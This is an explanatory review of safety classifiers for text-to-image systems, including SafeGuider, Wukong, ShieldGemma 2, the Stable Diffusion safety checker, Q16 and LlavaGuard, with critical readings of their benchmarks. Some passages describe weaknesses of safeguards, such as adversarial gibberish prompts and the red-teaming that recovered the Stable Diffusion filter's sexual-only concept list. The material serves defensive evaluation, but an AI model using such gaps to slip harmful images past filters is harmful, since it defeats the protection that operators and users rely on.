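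SafeGuider's classifier is a small three-layer network that converts the 768 numbers into a safety score between 0 and 1. The developers assembled 19,860 prompts and trained the classifier on about 80% of them. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes to the generator unchanged. For any other prompt, SafeGuider tries removing different combinations of words until the score is high enough and the embedding still resembles the original. The user then gets a related but safer picture instead of a refusal.

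*GuardT2I* (Yang et al., 2024) uses a language model to turn a prompt's embeddings back into readable text. If a meaningless string has almost the same embedding as a description of a naked person, the reconstructed text should mention nudity, and software or a moderator can check it. The text also helps explain why the system blocked a prompt, which a compact classifier's numerical score does not. But the operator has to run an additional language model, and the reconstruction may introduce errors.

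SafeGuider compares both detectors with commercial moderation services. The harmful prompts below come from I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts written by Lexica users. The harmless ones are captions of ordinary photographs.

| Detector | Sexual I2P prompts missed | Other I2P prompts missed | Harmless captions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0% | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 82.0% | 85.2% | 0.15% |
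| GuardT2I | 25.5% | 33.7% | 47.7% |
| SafeGuider | 5.5% | 1.4% | 0.15% |

GuardT2I caught far more of these prompts than the commercial services did, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' own results on adversarial prompts. But it let through only 52% of the harmless captions in the table and 27% of those in another collection, too few for a public image service. A different threshold might have given a better balance, so these figures apply only to the configuration that SafeGuider's developers ran.

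In its developers' tests, SafeGuider missed no more than 5.5% of the prompts in any of four collections it had not been trained on. This is impressive because, as *AEIOU* warns, a defence against one family of attacks may fail against another. Classification added almost no time, but removing words from the unsafe prompts raised the average time per picture from 65 to 77 seconds on the developers' equipment.

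The choice of prompts may make SafeGuider look better than it is, though. Most of its harmful training examples come from the collection that Li, Chen and colleagues made for *ART*. They call the prompts safe because three text classifiers had not flagged them, while SafeGuider's developers treat them as attacks. OpenAI Moderation, another text classifier, missed 97% of the sexual prompts in a held-out part of this collection. That is unsurprising, since the prompts were included because text classifiers had passed them.

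The prompts also differ in style. Gallery users often list artists, lighting effects and art websites, while SafeGuider's harmless examples are mostly plain captions, such as a lady flying a kite in a park. A classifier could separate the two groups partly by style. The low false positive rates come from tests on captions, so they don't measure how often SafeGuider would flag a harmless gallery-style prompt for a fantasy portrait.

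SafeGuider also depends on a particular text encoder. Supporting the larger of FLUX's two encoders required compressing the embeddings and retraining the classifier. An operator using a general text classifier can change generators without this work.

### Wukong: checking while the picture forms

Even a perfect prompt classifier can't determine what the picture will show, because that also depends on the seed, a number that sets the starting noise. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) generated two pictures from the same suggestive prompt about a woman touching a man's bare skin. A vision-language model labelled one sexual and found nothing unsafe in the other.

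They repeated this with 7,640 prompts, most of them intended to produce unsafe images, using ten seeds for each. Just over half of the images were unsafe, but 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. A prompt classifier assigns the same label to all ten images from a prompt, so it would often be wrong about individual images.

Wukong checks an image while it is being generated. At each step, the generator's cross-attention layers match regions of the unfinished image to words in the prompt. Wukong reuses one of these layers but replaces the prompt with words for seven kinds of harm, such as violence and self-harm. A small trained network converts the resulting matches into seven probabilities, and Wukong stops generation if any of them is above 0.5.

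By default, the check runs at the tenth of about 50 steps. The picture still looks like noise at that point, but much of its content has already formed. When Liu and colleagues started a picture with a prompt about a girl covered in blood and switched after one step to a prompt about a dog on grass, the finished picture still contained blood.

On its own test set, Wukong labelled 94.5% of the images correctly, compared with 76.1% for OpenAI Moderation, the best text-only method. But GPT-4o-mini labelled the images for both training and testing, so Wukong may have learned to repeat some of that model's mistakes. On I2P, a collection Wukong had not trained on, the lead was smaller, 85.8% to 74.9%.

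Liu and colleagues describe Wukong's accuracy as comparable to that of image filters, but they did not compare the two directly. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Wukong beats classifiers that see only the prompt.

The Wukong paper also estimates that the system reaches a decision in 1.9 seconds, compared with more than 10 seconds for generating a full image and then checking it. In the paper's timings of the separate stages, 50 steps and the final decoding take about 7.9 seconds, so the speedup may be closer to fourfold than fivefold. The system saves time only on requests it blocks, and each allowed image takes about an eighth of a second longer.

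Wukong reuses a cross-attention layer from the U-Net, a network found in older image generators. Liu and colleagues tested it on three versions of Stable Diffusion that use a U-Net. Many newer generators, including FLUX, use transformers instead, so a developer would have to adapt the method for them.

### How the choice of labels changes the ranking

OpenAI Moderation did very badly on I2P in the SafeGuider tests, but Liu and colleagues ranked it first among the text-only methods on the same collection. Their main measure was ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen unsafe item a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. OpenAI Moderation scored 0.82 on I2P, while AEIOU and Latent Guard, which both use text-encoder representations, scored 0.68 and 0.62.

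Most of this disagreement probably comes from what each team counted as unsafe. The SafeGuider developers counted every I2P prompt as unsafe. Liu and colleagues instead labelled the image each prompt produced, and found that only 32% of images from I2P prompts were unsafe. A detector should therefore block nearly all I2P prompts by the SafeGuider standard, but allow many of them by Liu and colleagues' standard.

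The ROC AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold, so a service that ranks prompts well can still miss most harmful ones at its usual threshold. The two teams may have used different versions of OpenAI's service. Labels based on the images are more relevant to an operator who mainly wants to keep harmful pictures from users, while an operator who wants to identify people with harmful intentions may care more about the prompts.

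### Combining the two kinds of check

Alibaba's *InGuard* combines a classifier for prompt embeddings with a later check on the partly generated image. The prompt classifier averages the embeddings of all the tokens instead of relying on the final one, and it scores pornography, gore and protected characters separately. The text encoders in current generators can be much larger than the compact models that companies often use to screen prompts quickly, and InGuard benefits from that capacity without running another language model.

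The grades determine which prompts InGuard blocks and which it edits. A protected character alone leads only to editing. To find the words to edit, InGuard replaces each word in turn, encodes the prompt again and measures how much unsafe meaning remains. It then blends a cleaned embedding with the original:

new embedding = (1 − *γ*) · original + *γ* · cleaned

*γ* is close to 1 for words that seem to carry the forbidden meaning and close to 0 for the rest. The extra encoding slows the method on long prompts. The team acknowledges that the measure is only a rough guide, since replacing one word also changes the embeddings of the others.

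With InGuard, 97.9 to 98.8% of the outputs from five current generators were safe. This matched or exceeded the safety of a conventional pair of prompt and image classifiers, and InGuard disturbed harmless requests 57.5 to 73.5% less. The team tested InGuard on its own benchmark and produced the training and test prompts by the same method. The rule on protected characters covers only five, including Elsa and SpongeBob, and InGuard can recognise just one of them per prompt.

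### Guard models in 2026

Guard models such as Llama Guard remain easier to adopt than these specialised detectors because they don't need access to the generator's internals. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares Llama Guard 3 and 4 with newer alternatives. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, which sells guard models and has several in the comparison. Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently, and it published the instructions it gave the models.

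Each model classified 7,232 prompts from three collections. ToxicChat contains messages from users of a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. WildGuardTest mixes synthetic and human-written prompts. XSTest checks for over-refusal, with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe ones. Artificial Analysis calculated an F1 score for each collection and averaged the three, so the 450 prompts in XSTest count as much as the 5,083 in ToxicChat.

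Llama Guard used its built-in list of hazards, while ShieldGemma and some other models used a policy written by Artificial Analysis. ToxicChat's labels are about toxicity, but Llama Guard's list has no general category for insults or swearing, so an answer that is correct under that list can be scored as an error. One of NVIDIA's models has categories for profanity and harassment, which probably fit ToxicChat's labels better.

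Artificial Analysis concludes that no guard model is best for every product. It suggests that creative tools should generally favour models that let harmless requests through, even if they miss a few unsafe ones, while child-safety products should do the reverse. That advice is hard to apply to an image generator used by both adults and children.

All three collections are also made for testing chatbots, and the models saw only text. Image prompts can be lists of subjects and styles with no question or instruction, and the same word can be harmless in one prompt and explicit in another. *SafeGuider* gives the example of bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones". Neither *SafeGuider* nor Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard on image prompts, so its results with chatbots are a weak basis for choosing it to protect an image generator. An operator would learn more by running Llama Guard on its own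 users' prompts, generating several images from each, and having people label the images.

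## ShieldGemma: classifying an image against a written policy

ShieldGemma 2 is an image classifier that Google released in March 2025. Anyone can download it after accepting Google's licence. The operator supplies an image and a written policy, and the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning a violation is more likely. The *ShieldGemma 2 model card* recommends it for checking images that users upload to vision-language models and for checking the output of image generators. Meta rules out using Llama Guard to check image generators' output.

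### ShieldGemma 1, the text version

Google built ShieldGemma 1 in 2024 on Gemma 2, its family of openly available language models. ShieldGemma 1 checks whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply violates a single policy, such as the one on hate speech, whereas Llama Guard checks text against a whole list of categories at once.

Google produced most of the training text with language models. From a pool of about 134,000 examples it selected 15,000, favouring those that were hardest for an earlier Gemma model to classify. Three people labelled each example, and Google used the majority label. It trained on 10,500 of the examples, about as many as Meta had used for the first Llama Guard, and kept the rest for testing. It also copied training examples, changed the ethnicity, religion or gender mentioned in them, and kept the original label, so that the model would be less likely to treat the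 mention of a group as a sign of hate.

The three model sizes performed almost equally well. On Google's own test prompts, the best F1 was 0.825 for the smallest model and 0.830 for the largest. On ToxicChat, the scores were 0.704 and 0.729. Training covered six harms, but Google reported results for only four of them. It left out violence and obscenity, which had only 70 and 40 examples in the test set.

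### How Google made the training images

For the image version, Google needed many pictures close to the boundary of each policy. General-purpose collections contain few of these, so Zeng and colleagues generated their own. Google's data generator took the written policy, its exceptions and a few examples, and produced separate tree-shaped lists of topics, people shown, contexts, regions and image styles. In the topic tree, a broad subject such as terrorism branches into narrower ones such as arms and ammunition.

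The generator then took one end point from each tree and combined them into an image request. In one of Google's examples, the end points were terrorism, arms and ammunition, social media, Africa and pointillism. The resulting request was for a pointillist painting of a gunman firing into a busy market in Marrakech. With this method, five trees with only 20 end points each would allow 3.2 million different requests.

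Google's Imagen generated about 10,000 images for each of the three policies, in various shapes and resolutions. The team reviewed the results and adjusted the trees, the examples and the settings over several rounds.

The team added 120,000 images from WebLI, a Google collection of about 10 billion web images with captions, because a classifier trained only on generated pictures would have handled photographs poorly. They drew a large random sample from WebLI, ran a text classifier on the captions, and kept the images whose captions scored above 0.1 for at least one harm. They then chose the 120,000 at random from those images.

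A cut-off of 0.1 is low, so many of these images were probably harmless pictures of sensitive subjects, such as a shooting range. A classifier needs such images to learn to distinguish harmless pictures from ones that violate the policy. But the method can only find images whose captions suggest a problem, so the training set probably left out gory photographs with harmless captions.

### Borderline cases from two classifiers that disagree

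The third source of images was a search for hard cases, which Zeng and colleagues call borderline adversarial data generation. They looked for image prompts that ShieldGemma 1 classified differently from a much larger Gemini model. They treated Gemini's classification as correct, so each disagreement counted as a false alarm or a miss by ShieldGemma 1. They then generated images from those prompts and added them to the training data.

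The method concentrates training on requests that a small classifier has trouble classifying. This is useful because most randomly generated requests are plainly harmless or plainly harmful, and a model learns little from more of them. The method also needs no human reviewers. Its weakness is that it relies on the two models' disagreement about a prompt's text, and a prompt that is hard to classify can produce a picture that is easy to classify. For example, a description of a chef butchering a pig might be hard for a text classifier, while the picture clearly shows a kitchen.

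Removing these images from the training data lowered F1 on Google's own benchmark from 0.937 to 0.913 for dangerous content and from 0.850 to 0.823 for violence. F1 for sexual content stayed at 0.886. Most of the gain from including the images came from higher precision. With about 500 test images per policy, that means roughly 13 fewer false alarms for dangerous content and 10 fewer for violence.

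### Labels and training

Gemini 2 Flash labelled the training images for ShieldGemma 2, whereas people had labelled the examples for the text version. Google gave Gemini the detailed policy and a few worked examples, and instructed it to break each decision into a tree of smaller questions. Google can therefore label images for a new policy after writing only a handful of examples. But ShieldGemma 2 may also have learned Gemini's mistakes, since the labels were the only definition of "unsafe" it trained on.

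Zeng and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a vision-language model. The correct answer was just "Yes" or "No" for a random half of the data, and a short structured record with the verdict and a reason for the other half. Another language model had written these reasons by simplifying Gemini's longer ones. The team aimed to improve the model's reasoning about safety as well as its accuracy. They did not report a version trained only on plain answers, so the benefit of the reasons is unknown.

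The model receives an image, the text of one policy and the question of whether the image violates it. The prompt also includes instructions to follow the policy's exact wording and add no interpretation. Checking an image against all three default policies therefore takes three queries. The image and most of the instructions stay the same across these queries, so Google recommends storing and reusing the intermediate results.

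### Turning "Yes" and "No" into a score

As with Llama Guard, the score comes from the probabilities of the possible first tokens, which here are "Yes" and "No". Both versions of ShieldGemma combine the two with the same formula:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + *a*) / (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + exp(LL(No)/*T*) + 2*a*)

- LL(Yes) and LL(No) are log-likelihoods, the natural logarithms of the probabilities of the two tokens.
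- exp is the exponential function, which reverses the logarithm. When *T* is 1, exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) is simply the probability of "Yes".
- *T* is the temperature. A value above 1 brings the two quantities closer together and a value below 1 moves them further apart.
- *a* is a constant that allows for uncertainty. The formula adds it once for "Yes" and once for "No", which is why the denominator contains 2*a*, and this moves the score towards 0.5.

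Suppose that the probability of "Yes" is 0.30 and that of "No" is 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, and that *T* is 1. With *a* = 0, the score is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60) = 0.333

With *a* = 0.1, it is

(0.30 + 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.60 + 0.20) = 0.40 / 1.10 = 0.364

The constant matters more when the model gives little probability to either word. With probabilities of 0.03 and 0.06, the score would be 0.333 if *a* = 0 and 0.448 if *a* = 0.1. The higher score is reasonable because, when the model is most likely to write something else, these probabilities are only weak evidence for "No".

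The operator blocks the image if the score is above a threshold. For the image with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60, the verdict depends on all three choices:

| Setting | Score | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.35 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1, *a* = 0 | 0.333 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| *T* = 1, *a* = 0.1 | 0.364 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| *T* = 2, *a* = 0 | 0.414 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

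A children's drawing app might use a threshold of 0.30 and block this image, along with more harmless ones, while a film studio might use 0.50 and allow it. Neither *T* nor *a* can move a score across 0.50, because the score is above 0.50 only when "Yes" is more likely than "No". At any other threshold they can change the verdict, so an operator who copies a threshold from another system should also copy its *T* and *a*. Google used *T* = 1 and *a* = 0 for its published results with the text version. It also warned that this version could be too cautious and advised users to adjust the threshold to their needs.

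### Results on Google's own benchmark

Google tested ShieldGemma 2 on about 500 generated images for each policy and compared it with GPT-4o mini, LlavaGuard, and Gemma 3 without the safety training. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1.

| Model | Sexually explicit | Dangerous content | Violence and gore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 87.6% / 89.7% / 0.886 | 95.6% / 91.9% / 0.937 | 80.3% / 90.4% / 0.850 |
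| Gemma 3 | 77.7% / 87.9% / 0.825 | 75.9% / 94.5% / 0.842 | 78.2% / 82.2% / 0.801 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.3% / 97.7% / 0.803 | 84.4% / 99.0% / 0.910 | 40.2% / 100% / 0.573 |
| LlavaGuard, Google's policy | 67.2% / 98.9% / 0.800 | 82.3% / 89.6% / 0.858 | 39.8% / 100% / 0.570 |
| LlavaGuard, its own policy | 47.6% / 93.1% / 0.630 | 67.0% / 100% / 0.803 | 36.8% / 100% / 0.538 |

ShieldGemma 2 had the highest F1 for all three harms, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. GPT-4o mini caught every violent image, but judging by its precision, it also flagged about 70% of the harmless ones, compared with about 10% for ShieldGemma 2.

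The F1 figures for dangerous content are less impressive than they look, because two thirds of the test images were unsafe. A classifier that flagged every image would have had an F1 of 0.80, and LlavaGuard scored almost exactly that with its own policy. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* gives a very different result for the same entry, with a recall of 47.2% and an F1 of 0.557. An operator choosing between the two classifiers would need to know which of Google's two figures is right.

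Zeng and colleagues also used the best threshold for ShieldGemma 2 and Gemma 3, but not for the other models. This helped ShieldGemma 2 only slightly, since its F1 fell by 0.8% when it gave plain answers instead. A higher threshold might have helped GPT-4o mini more, because it flagged too much. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, averaged 89.1% for ShieldGemma 2, 6.8% better than Gemma 3 and 12.9% better than GPT-4o mini. This suggests that the choice of thresholds was not the main reason for ShieldGemma 2's lead.

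### Does ShieldGemma 2 outperform its competitors?

Zeng and colleagues describe ShieldGemma 2's performance as state-of-the-art on Google's policies. That limit matters because the benchmark favored their model in several ways. The test images came from the same kind of pipeline as the generated training images, using similar topic trees and combined requests. A classifier trained on such images could learn their typical subjects and style, an opportunity its competitors didn't have. Google acknowledged this problem with the text version, saying that its lead over GPT-4 was expected because the training and test data were similar.

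The labels also followed the policies that Google had trained its model on, as in the relabelled UnsafeBench set. The comparison with Gemma 3 is the most informative because both models have the same design and both had tuned thresholds. In that comparison, the extra training raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.10 on images of this kind.

The external test used images that Google had not generated, the 603 relabelled pictures from UnsafeBench.

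| Model | Sexually explicit, F1 | Dangerous content, false positive rate | Violence and gore, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.642 | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.504 | 6.2% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.571 | 7.7% | 37.5% |
| LlavaGuard, Google's policy | 0.421 | 31.4% | 59.9% |

For sexual content, every model did much worse than on the internal benchmark, but ShieldGemma 2 still led GPT-4o mini by a similar margin. This is fairly good evidence that the lead does not depend entirely on Google's own images.

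The false positive rates in the other two columns mean little without recall, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero. For dangerous content, Zeng and colleagues report a recall of 100% for ShieldGemma 2 and 80% for both Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini. Few unsafe images remained after the relabelling, so that gap could come from a handful of pictures, or a single one if there were only five. They give no recall for violence, but the low false positive rate there is still useful to an operator whose main complaint about other classifiers is that they block harmless pictures.

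### Tests by other groups

Researchers outside Google published several tests of ShieldGemma 2 in 2026. Most found much weaker performance, though they usually measured it against definitions that Google had not trained it on.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers on UnsafeBench, using that dataset's labels. ShieldGemma 2 has an F1 of 0.729 for sexual images, 0.575 for violence and only 0.150 for self-harm. Its overall F1 is 0.473, below the 0.565 of GLM-4V, a general-purpose vision-language model with no special safety training. The self-harm score may be low partly because Google's rule on dangerous content covers instructions for suicide but not every picture of a person who has hurt themselves. The classifier would still be a poor fit for an operator who needs to catch such pictures.

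Two other tests found ShieldGemma close to useless for sexual content, but both results are questionable. Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,054 UnsafeBench images in *KidsNanny*, a paper promoting their own commercial classifier. They report precision of 65.0%, recall of 93.6% and an F1 of 0.767. About 65% of the images were unsafe, so flagging every image would have given nearly the same precision and a higher F1, 0.786.

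Panchal and colleagues' figures are inconsistent. A recall of 93.6% means that ShieldGemma 2 missed 44 of the 683 unsafe images. But in a separate analysis of 257 of the same images, those that combine pictures and text, they report a recall of 40%, which would mean 93 misses, more than in the whole set. They also compare their F1 with Google's 0.642 for sexual content, but Google had relabelled its images under a narrower policy, so the two scores measure different things.

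Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested a classifier they call ShieldGemma on their 1,500 human-rated images. It was presumably the second version, because it judged images. For sexual content, its ROC AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, while OpenAI's moderation service reached 0.92. For violence, ShieldGemma scored 0.79. The result for sexual content is hard to reconcile with Google's results and those of Piao and colleagues. An error in running the model could explain it, as could a weakness specific to these images. Until somebody repeats the test, an operator should check ShieldGemma 2 on a sample of labelled sexual images before relying on it.

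### Following a policy that changes

Google's documents present custom policies as one of ShieldGemma 2's main advantages. An operator can replace the default text with, say, a rule against cigarettes, and the formula will still produce a score. It is less clear whether that score reflects the new rule.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing classifiers the same image under different policies. One policy might allow nudity in medical teaching, while another bans it everywhere. The benchmark has 2,000 image-policy combinations, made from 265 images. Its policy shift score uses pairs with the same image but different correct verdicts, and a classifier gets credit only if it judges both correctly.

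A classifier that ignored the policy would score 0, since it would give the same answer twice, and one that guessed at random would score about 25. ShieldGemma 2 scored 4.5, with an accuracy of 50.8%, so its verdict hardly ever changed in the right direction when the policy changed. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6, while Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6.

The test was harder than ordinary use. Each prompt contained seven policies, but Google had trained ShieldGemma 2 to consider one short policy at a time. Song and colleagues also chose images close to the boundary between policies. Still, the result fits the model's training, which covered only three harms. The model could do well in training by learning what those harms look like and paying little attention to the policy's wording.

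Google warns that ShieldGemma 2 is highly sensitive to a policy's wording and may behave unpredictably when that wording is ambiguous or subtle. A small change in wording could therefore alter the score without making the model follow the policy as the operator intended. Anyone who writes a custom policy should test it on both images it allows and images it forbids.

### Text, image sequences and missing harms

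Besides overlaid text and the restriction to three harms, Zeng and colleagues also list as a limit that ShieldGemma 2 judges one image at a time, so it can't assess a conversation or comic strip that spans several images. The requests used to produce the generated training images were also all in English.

The limit on text matters more now that image generators can draw detailed documents and diagrams. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study images that are harmful because of what people could do with them, such as diagrams of dangerous procedures, forged records and imitation app screens. They tested ShieldGemma 2 on 500 generated images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of the same types. It flagged 5.6% of the harmful images and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so it couldn't tell the two groups apart.

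Many of these images, such as the forged records, fall outside Google's three policies. But the dangerous content policy is broad enough to cover a clear diagram of a dangerous procedure. The classifier appears to detect weapons and violence rather than the procedure a diagram shows.

ShieldGemma 2 can miss harms that Google's default policies don't cover. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected images that participants in the Global South had identified as harmful, then ran ShieldGemma 2 on them with all three default policies and a threshold of 0.5. It classified 55.5% of the images as safe. Some of these may not be classification errors, because participants could object to images that break none of the three policies. But a company that relied on the classifier would still let through images that these users consider harmful, and lowering the threshold would not reliably catch harms that the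 policies don't mention.

### Plans for a successor, and newer rivals

Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins (2025) said in *Safer and Multimodal*, published when Google launched ShieldGemma 2, that they hoped to offer smaller sizes, cover more harms and align the model with the MLCommons list "in the near future". Google's developer page, last updated in January 2026, still listed neither a third version nor a smaller ShieldGemma 2.

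Other companies have since developed similar classifiers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) starts from the same 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. It accepts a prompt with an optional image, reply and custom policy, so it can use context that ShieldGemma 2 lacks. However, NVIDIA designed it for conversations with language models, not specifically for checking generated images.

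*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same score as ShieldGemma, with *T* = 1 and *a* = 0, in a model of 3 billion parameters. It differs mainly in its training, which pairs the same content with several questions. A violent text might come with one question about violence, where the answer is "yes", and another about kidnapping, where the answer is "no". To answer both correctly, the model has to use the question and not just recognise that the content is generally unsafe. The training likewise pairs images with questions about closely related harms that the images don't show. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, Shieldstral caught 44% of the harmful diagrams, records and screens and flagged none of the harmless ones.

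## How other image classifiers work and compare

Many researchers who test image generators use older and smaller classifiers than ShieldGemma 2. Qu and colleagues describe a common pairing of NudeNet, which detects nudity, with Q16, which covers most other harms. An image counts as unsafe if either classifier flags it. Small classifiers like these run quickly, but each covers only some harms. Newer classifiers are adapted from whole vision-language models, so they cover more harms but need more computation.

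### NudeNet: detecting body parts

NudeNet takes an image and returns a list of the body parts it finds. According to the *NudeNet* page on PyPI, an online library of Python software, each entry has a label, a confidence score and the position of a box around the body part. The page's example includes an exposed belly with a score of 0.80 and a woman's face with 0.79. The labels distinguish exposed parts from covered ones, and some also distinguish women from men.

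NudeNet's operator must decide which labels count as unsafe and how high their scores must be. One research team might count only exposed genitals and breasts while another adds buttocks, so NudeNet results in two papers can measure different things.

NudeNet can't detect violence or hate symbols and would probably miss a sexual scene that shows little skin. Its labels also don't distinguish a medical photograph from pornography. The developer calls it the best open-source option for detecting nudity, but a notice on PyPI says he has become busy and is looking for people to help maintain it.

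### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion comes with an image classifier that replaces blocked pictures with a black image. Its developers did not document how it works, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the design from the source code.

The checker uses CLIP to turn the finished image into an embedding, then compares it with 17 stored embeddings. Each stored embedding came from a short text that names a forbidden concept. CLIP places images near texts that describe them, so a picture of a naked person should be close to the embedding of "nudity". The measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

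cos(*x*, *c*) = (*x* · *c*) / (|*x*| |*c*|)

Here *x* is the image's embedding and *c* is a concept's. Their similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The checker blocks the image if any of the 17 similarities is above the threshold set for that concept.

Three further "special care" concepts can make the checker stricter. If an image is close to one of them, the checker lowers the thresholds for the other 17 concepts. For example, the checker would normally allow an image with a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.20, but would block it if a special care concept had lowered the threshold to 0.19.

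The developers published the embeddings without the words behind them, to limit users' exposure to explicit terms. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by encoding long lists of candidates and looking for matches. They found 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concern sex or nudity, and the three special care concepts describe children. The checker therefore does not screen for violence or gore, even in pictures of children.

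A single embedding also represents the whole picture, so a small explicit part may have little effect if the rest of the scene is harmless. CLIP's associations can cause false alarms too. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden's, Penélope Cruz's, "a man" or "a woman".

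### Q16 and the multi-headed classifier: small additions to CLIP

Q16 also compares an image's embedding with stored ones, but its developers trained the stored embeddings on examples instead of taking them from chosen words. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) introduced Q16 as a tool for documenting image collections. The name refers to a question about offensive content in a standard questionnaire for datasets.

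Q16 has two stored embeddings, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones, and it gives each image the label of the closer one. The developers left CLIP unchanged and adjusted the two embeddings to fit SMID, a database of photographs that people had rated on moral questions. Q16 doesn't identify the category of harm. The "morally negative" label is broad and includes harm, inequality and degradation, but Qu and colleagues concluded that it doesn't cover sexual content, so researchers add NudeNet.

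Q16 can also flag a harmless picture of a dangerous object. It marked over 40,000 of the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet as unsafe. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) flagged about 20,000 with their own classifier. They then inspected the images by hand and found that Q16 failed to separate harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones. Their team included two of Q16's developers.

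The multi-headed classifier, from *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), feeds an image's CLIP embedding to five small trained networks. Each network checks for one harm: sexual, violent, shocking, hateful or political content. The classifier can therefore flag one harm or several, and the extra networks add little computation because CLIP processes the image only once. It has no network for self-harm or fraud. The developers had only 800 labelled images, all made by image generators, so the classifier was not trained on photographs.

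### LlavaGuard and PerspectiveVision: trained vision-language models

LlavaGuard takes an image and a written policy. The default policy has nine categories, each with one list of what an image may show and another of what it may not. An operator can move an item from one list to the other, or permit a whole category. LlavaGuard outputs a rating of safe or unsafe, the category that best fits the image, and a written rationale. An image can fit a category without violating the policy. In ImageNet, LlavaGuard assigned about 36,000 images to weapons or substance abuse but rated only 11,000 of them unsafe.

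To build LlavaGuard's training data, Helff and colleagues started with SMID, added pictures from web searches, and had people label them all. To teach the model to follow a changed policy, they created "policy exceptions" by taking unsafe images, rewriting the policy to permit the relevant category, and changing the label to "safe". Another model wrote the training rationales after receiving the correct rating and category. Because LlavaGuard learned from explanations that justify a known answer, a convincing rationale from it is weak evidence that its rating is right.

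The developers compared two sizes of LlavaGuard with other models on 824 test examples. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on unsafe examples and its accuracy on safe ones.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision | Policy exception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion parameters | 90.8% | 91.4% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| LlavaGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 88.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% | 87.1% |
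| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 56.0% | 81.1% | 77.3% |
| ImageGuard | 71.0% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 27.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 66.9% | 45.2% | 47.5% | 60.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 50.3% | 0.6% | 100% | 66.9% |

Llama Guard 3 Vision caught about one unsafe image in 180, which supports Meta's warning against using its classifiers on images alone. Yet it beat OpenAI's moderation model on the policy exception score. That score is the harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and the share of policy exceptions judged correctly, and the correct answer to every exception is "safe". A model that labels almost everything safe gets all of them right:

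2 × 100 × 50.3 / (100 + 50.3) = 66.9

The score is therefore informative only for a model that also catches unsafe images. PolicyShiftGuard's test avoids this problem because a classifier has to change its verdict when the policy changes. ImageGuard, the judge that comes with T2ISafety, had the opposite weakness. Its score of 27.0% implies it got only about a sixth of the exceptions right, so it mostly kept flagging images that the new policy permitted.

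PerspectiveVision takes an image and a list of harm categories, which the user chooses from UnsafeBench's 11. It returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the category, and gives no rationale. Qu and colleagues trained it on UnsafeBench images. To make it follow the user's choice of categories, they used much the same training method as Meta had for the first Llama Guard. The main version is a fine-tuned copy of LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model. Two simpler versions use CLIP.

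LlavaGuard's main gap is in generated images, which its developers say they would like to add to the training data. Reviewers agreed with 88% of its ratings of real and generated images, but they could see LlavaGuard's answers before deciding. PerspectiveVision was trained on thousands of generated images, but nearly all of them came from Stable Diffusion.

### What UnsafeBench found

UnsafeBench contains 5,060 real images from LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, and 5,086 generated images from Lexica. The first version of the paper reports a kappa of 0.47 for agreement between the human labelers, while the 2025 conference version reports 0.697 for the same numbers of safe and unsafe images. The labels may therefore be more consistent than the first figure suggests, though the reason for the increase isn't clear.

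Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers. Five were small: NudeNet, the Stable Diffusion checker, Q16, the multi-headed classifier, and a sexual-image detector from LAION, the organisation behind LAION-5B. The other three were the general vision-language models LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V. The NudeNet model they tested labelled whole images instead of locating body parts, so its results may not apply to the current detector. The team scored each small classifier only on the harms it was meant to cover.

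These are the F1 scores for sexual and violent images:

| Classifier | Sexual, real | Sexual, generated | Violent, real | Violent, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
| LAION's detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| Q16 | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
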